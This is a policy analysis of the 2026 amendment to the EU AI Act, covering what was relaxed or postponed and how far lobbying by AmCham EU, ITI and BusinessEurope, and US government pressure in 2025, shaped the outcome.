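The concession on machinery was limited. The amendment moved only machinery out of Section A, leaving the other 11 original entries, including medical devices, toys and radio equipment. The Commission must also write requirements matching the high-risk rules into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots should end up with one set of rules covering both machinery and AI, instead of two separate sets.

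The new Article 2(13) offers narrower relief for the products left in Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where product law already protects people at least as well as a particular AI Act requirement. It can then limit that requirement, provided that overall protection does not fall. The benefit to medical device manufacturers depends on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

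The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference no longer meets the high-risk test.

The amended Act partly addresses a complaint in BusinessEurope's July 2025 paper. BusinessEurope objected to the Commission's view that AI in radio equipment could be high-risk even if the manufacturer followed harmonised standards, and wanted such products out of the high-risk class. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer that follows the right standards can still avoid an outside assessment where product law allows it, but this does not change the product's classification.

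AmCham EU and ITI got less on labelling than the Commission had first offered. Generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). The extension did not cover later systems or the deepfake duty.

The amendment also kept the duty to register in the database, but removed two items from the form, including the provider's short summary of why it considered the system not to be high-risk. The provider must still document its full assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

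BusinessEurope's clearest success was on monitoring. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template instead of a binding one. The recitals justify the change by the need for monitoring "tailored to their organisation", which is very close to BusinessEurope's argument.

The AI Office gained exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and of those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products and critical infrastructure. AmCham EU had asked mainly for central control over the writing of rules rather than supervision. Large American companies may still prefer one supervisor in Brussels to 27 national ones, though the AI Office can also inspect and fine them.

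As well as relaxing rules, the amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. AmCham EU and ITI had supported this ban in principle. The amendment also made companies liable to fines if they fail to give required information to a business that turns their system into a high-risk one.

### Could companies comply without standards?

The associations argued for delay mainly because companies could not reasonably follow the high-risk rules before the standards existed. AmCham EU wrote of a "practical impossibility" for businesses that needed to adapt existing systems. The EU gave a milder explanation in the recitals of the amended law, saying that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected".

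Harmonised standards are voluntary, however, and most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products. A provider of recruitment software could use its own methods to test for bias, write its documentation and appoint people to oversee the system, though a regulator might later find those methods inadequate. Compliance without the standards is therefore more expensive and less certain, but calling it "impossible" is too strong.

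The argument is much stronger for some Annex I products. A manufacturer can avoid outside assessment only by following standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. If neither exists, an outside body must assess the product. If national authorities have not yet approved enough of these bodies, the manufacturer may be unable to sell the product, even if it was carefully engineered.

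The March 2026 letter also cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system would face initial costs of up to €319,000, and up to €150,000 a year after that. These costs are large for a small company, but most would remain after the standards arrived, so they are a stronger reason to change the requirements than to postpone them.

Other groups opposed any pause. On 9 July 2025, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. In October, the civil liberties network Liberties said in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that calls to stop the clock should be "rejected out of hand".

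Their position seems too absolute for a manufacturer that cannot find an approved assessment body. But the industry papers said little about how delay would harm other people. Someone rejected by an AI system for a job or a loan has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's high-risk protections.

Some systems could have much longer to comply. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the postponement moved the cut-off to a later date. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software changes often, so the exemption may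 not last long, but it gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, criticises the delay from the opposite direction. It argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". On that view, the delay only gives Brussels more time. This is a fair criticism of the new dates, but less so of the machinery change and the narrower definition of a safety component.

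The German-registered position paper blamed the late standards on the complexity of building consensus. The Commission had given the work to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees bring together experts sent by national standards organisations. Companies usually supply many of those experts, so industry was partly waiting for a process in which it took part. That is not evidence that companies slowed the work to win a delay.

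### Since the amendment

AmCham EU quickly moved on to other laws. Its news item on the April statement, *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026), now appears beside an October 2026 position paper on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. AmCham EU objects to parts of the proposal that would restrict technology providers based on their origin. It wants criteria based on actual security risks, which would make it easier for American cloud companies to keep selling in Europe.

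On 24 and 25 November, members of its Digital Economy Committee made the same case to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. According to AmCham EU, they also discussed the Digital Omnibus and the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, and asked for simpler rules and continued openness to international investment.

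## How closely were they linked to US government pressure in 2025?

While the three groups were asking Brussels for a delay, the Trump administration was attacking EU digital rules in speeches, letters and tariff threats. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 some European lawmakers who had helped to shape the AI Act feared the Commission would weaken its rules because of both lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from Trump.

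A "link" between the groups and Washington could mean that they wanted the same changes or were in contact, that the groups asked Washington to press the EU, or that this pressure changed EU law. The evidence is good for shared aims but much weaker for the other claims, and it differs from group to group.

### What the US government did

American officials complained about many EU laws in 2025, and the AI Act was often not the main one.

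| Date | US act | Did it name the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris | Accounts differ |
| 21 February | White House memorandum on foreign digital rules | No |
| March | US Trade Representative's report on trade barriers | Yes, according to a US trade group |
| April | US Mission's letter on the GPAI Code of Practice | Yes, according to press sources |
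| 21 August | EU-US joint statement on trade | No |
| December | US Trade Representative's threat of retaliation | Not in the passages the press quoted |

Vance spoke at an AI summit with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in the audience. He said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, according to Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI summit* (2025). VOA reported that he criticised the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online content, and the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, wrote that he also criticised the AI Act, but this was a paraphrase. Vance may not have named the law, though he certainly attacked the EU's approach to AI.

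Ten days later Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or regulations unfairly burdened American companies. The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025) discusses digital services taxes at length and orders an investigation of EU and UK policies on online speech. It does not mention the AI Act, although its reference to regulations that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies is broad enough to cover the Act.

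The US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's trade negotiator, publishes a yearly report on foreign trade barriers. The 2025 edition added the AI Act as a new compliance burden, according to *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025) by NetChoice, an American technology trade association. NetChoice was delighted by the change, having criticised the previous year's report for ignoring such laws.

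The most direct intervention came in April, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the Mission argued against adopting the draft GPAI Code in its current form. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) cites a person familiar with the letter, who said the Mission also raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. The letter is not public, but a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received it.

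The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which set out the terms of that summer's trade deal, does not mention the AI Act. In it, the EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without saying which ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had said that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*.

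In December the USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It condemned "lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" but named no law in the passages quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines* (2025). The threat followed a €120 million fine on the social network X under the DSA, so content rules were a more immediate cause than the AI Act.

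### Shared aims before Trump's return

The US government had also objected to parts of the AI Act under Joe Biden. In October 2022 Euractiv reported that it had sent the Commission and officials in some EU capitals an unofficial paper calling for a narrower definition of AI and a broader exemption for general-purpose systems. AmCham EU's and BusinessEurope's papers from autumn 2022 show that both groups wanted much the same.

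In March 2023 the US Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from AmCham EU, wrote to the leaders of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the two sides (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). The recipients included US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. The Chamber asked the EU to return to the Act's "initial approach", which regulated specific uses, instead of applying high-risk requirements to all general-purpose AI. AmCham EU had made a similar request four months earlier, when it asked for a return to the original proposal.

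The Chamber's letter also opposed three measures that particularly concern exporters: applying the Act outside the EU, banning exports of prohibited systems, and giving regulators access to companies' source code.

The lobby groups and the US government could have taken similar positions without a joint plan. American companies develop most of the large general-purpose models, and the US government routinely defends its exporters. BusinessEurope reached a similar position on these models even though most companies in its member federations are more likely to buy them than build them.

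By 2025 the groups' aims had also diverged somewhat from the US government's. The US Mission concentrated on the GPAI Code, whereas AmCham EU and BusinessEurope mostly wanted more time for high-risk systems. BusinessEurope's request for a grace period for the Code was the closest to the US government's, but it was much milder than opposing the draft itself.

### Contact with Washington

In early 2025, ITI sent the Trump administration recommendations for its AI Action Plan, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*. The recommendations concerned US domestic AI policy, where ITI wanted risk-based rules, as it did in Europe.

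On 26 March ITI and seven other associations also signed a letter on technology and trade, which the Consumer Technology Association (2025) published. They asked the administration for a "comprehensive approach" to trade that took account of the industry's dependence on foreign markets and global supply chains. ITI was therefore lobbying Washington on trade, but the letter is too general to be evidence that it wanted action against the AI Act.

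There is less evidence for AmCham EU. As an association of American companies in Brussels, it probably spoke to the US Mission there, but there is no known record of the two coordinating on the Code or the delay in 2025. BusinessEurope had the least reason to go through Washington, because its national federations can lobby their own governments, which vote in the Council. There is no known record of it coordinating with the US government either.

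The lack of a record proves little, however, because the EU's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the EU institutions and would not normally include a private conversation between AmCham EU and an American diplomat.

Large companies could also go to the administration directly. At a Brussels event in February, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the draft Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the US government was ready to defend American technology companies. According to Volpicelli and colleagues, he said Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". Trump's February memorandum ordered the USTR to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harmed them.

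Meta, which was openly planning to brief Washington, has had an employee on AmCham EU's Policy Group and therefore a say in the association. But Meta was not necessarily speaking for AmCham EU. It had its own reasons to complain about the Code, which applies to developers of general-purpose models, and most AmCham EU members do not develop such models.

### Who asked Washington to press the EU?

The clearest request came from 14 American associations in a letter to Trump on 12 March 2025, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (2025). They complained of the EU's "highly prescriptive and overarching AI rules" and feared that other countries would copy these rules. They urged Trump to use "available diplomatic and economic tools to deter foreign governments" from adopting harmful models of regulation, and they wanted AI included in future trade negotiations.

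The US Chamber signed this letter, but ITI, AmCham EU and BusinessEurope did not. ITI's absence is notable because five of the signatories joined it in the other letter two weeks later. ITI may have disagreed with the request or preferred to make its own case. The USTR was inviting public comments on unfair foreign trade practices at the time, but it is unclear whether ITI complained about the AI Act there or elsewhere.

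The US Chamber did answer the USTR's invitation, on the same day as the letter to Trump. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* (2025) lists eight complaints about the EU in a country-by-country annex, on subjects such as medicines, medical devices, deforestation and methane, but none about the AI Act. Although the Chamber wanted Washington to confront the EU over AI, it opposed broad tariffs, which it said would raise prices for Americans and provoke retaliation.

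The Chamber had fewer reservations about the administration's view of AI. In March one of its policy directors praised Vance's Paris speech for moving the debate away from safety (Richards, 2025). In May a Chamber witness spoke at a House hearing that dealt with the AI Act. In testimony published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, the witness pointed to the progress of foreign competitors such as China's DeepSeek despite America's lead in private investment.

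On 6 June the Chamber backed a Polish proposal to stop the clock on the Act. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, argued that the Act placed its heaviest burdens on developers of general-purpose AI, most of them American, and that European businesses depended on those developers' models.

Helzer and Torres made a rather different case from AmCham EU's, although the two positions look similar. They listed the AI Office, the national authorities, guidance for particular sectors and the GPAI Code as unfinished parts of the system. They did not list harmonised standards, on which AmCham EU based its own proposal for delay less than a month later. Some companies probably belong to both associations, but the texts do not look like products of a single campaign.

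### Did the pressure change the Act?

American pressure seems to have had little visible effect on the rules it targeted most directly. After the US letter, the Commission refused to back down on the Code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The final version missed its planned date of 2 May, but an EU official told Euronews (2025) that this was because the Commission had received requests for a longer consultation.

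The GPAI obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned. Three days earlier, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, complained that American companies were being forced to sign the Code to access the European market, according to Bertuzzi (2025). The US letter may still have influenced the Code's final wording, but that is hard to judge while the letter remains secret.

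The changes the EU made in 2026 mostly concerned other issues. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but gave no grace period for the Code, which suggests that the EU was not trying to satisfy the US Mission.

In the August trade statement, the EU promised to work on American concerns about its laws on deforestation, carbon charges at the border and companies' responsibility for their supply chains, but there is no such written promise for the AI Act. The US Chamber had complained about those three laws in March. Even so, American pressure was not the only reason for the promise, since the Commission had already proposed changes to the supply chain law before the deal.

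Three weeks after the Omnibus proposal came out, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still unhappy about the EU's treatment of American technology companies. He said that the trade deal contained language about "no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The August statement does not contain those words, and its nearest equivalent is the promise on "unjustified" digital barriers.

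US pressure may have had an indirect effect. Commission officials who feared tariffs might have become more willing to ease the AI Act in the hope of improving relations, and they would have had good reason to deny it. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the timing fits other explanations at least as well.

### European reasons for delay

Doubts about the Act within Europe predated Trump's second term. France, Germany and Italy worried during the drafting that it would make Europe less competitive, according to RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025). In September 2024, two months before the US election, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness that made regulation a central concern in Brussels. The Commission then began a broad simplification programme that also covered many laws unrelated to AI.

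In mid-2025, pressure to delay or ease the AI Act came from several sources. By June, Poland, which then chaired the Council, had proposed a pause, and Virkkunen had indicated that the Commission might ease parts of the Act before they applied. In July, nearly 50 European chief executives also called for a pause. The standards were late too, for reasons that had little to do with Trump.

This explanation accounts for more of the outcome than American pressure does. Late standards affect the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed. Manufacturers had complained since 2021 about overlaps with product law, and machinery was the sector that got relief.

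The European and American causes partly overlap, though. Much of the European worry about competitiveness is about falling behind the United States. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trump vs Global Regulation* summarises an article by digital rights advocates who blame transatlantic competition over AI as well as Brussels' own deregulation and growing militarisation. That competition could have led the EU to loosen its rules even if Washington had made no threats.

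### Did Europe give in to Big Tech?

On the day the Commission published its proposal, Markus Beyrer said in BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that the package answered "legitimate and long-standing demands from European business owners" and was "about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure".

The demands were long-standing, and many came from European companies. But BusinessEurope had an obvious interest in saying so, because a concession to European employers is easier to defend than one to Trump or Google. Its partners also included American companies, so its own positions were not purely European. "Democratic responsiveness" is a generous description of a proposal that businesses wanted and dozens of civil society groups had opposed in advance.

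Critics had argued the opposite since the spring. Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the two campaign groups behind LobbyFacts, argued in a report on the GPAI Code that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken it. Euronews (2025), which covered the report, wrote that workshops mostly limited other participants, including small companies and publishers, to voting on questions and comments with emojis. If model developers can explain their objections in detail while publishers can only vote with emojis, the drafters will understand the developers' concerns much better.

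The report is better evidence about the Code than about the Omnibus. It appeared at the end of April 2025, almost seven months before the Commission proposed to amend the Act, and it focused more on individual companies' access than on trade associations' work. It also gives little support to the idea that Washington was in charge. One critic quoted by Euronews blamed the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness for opening the door to Big Tech, which implies that the Commission was a willing participant.

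The Omnibus amendment to the AI Act benefited makers of industrial machinery and any European company selling recruitment or credit-scoring software. Large American companies also gained from the delay, but the amendment did not exempt their most capable models from the GPAI rules. When the Omnibus came out, a consumer advocate said that it benefited Big Tech almost exclusively, but that is an exaggeration where the AI Act is concerned.

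### Where their interests part

American and European companies could agree on postponing an obligation that affected both, but they have less in common when a law restricts who may sell to whom. AmCham EU opposes the origin-based limits on suppliers in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. BusinessEurope has a harder choice, because such limits might benefit a European cloud company but raise costs for a manufacturer that relies on an American supplier.

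The groups' interests also differ over US retaliation. The nine companies that the USTR named in December included Siemens, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers after EU fines*. Restrictions on companies like these would hurt the European industry that BusinessEurope represents, whatever their effect on the AI Act.

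European retaliation could hurt AmCham EU's members. In its March filing, the US Chamber warned that governments might respond to American tariffs by acting against US service industries or refusing to buy from US companies. American firms with large European operations would be among the easiest targets. They may welcome Washington's help against a particular rule, but a trade war could cost them far more than complying with the AI Act.
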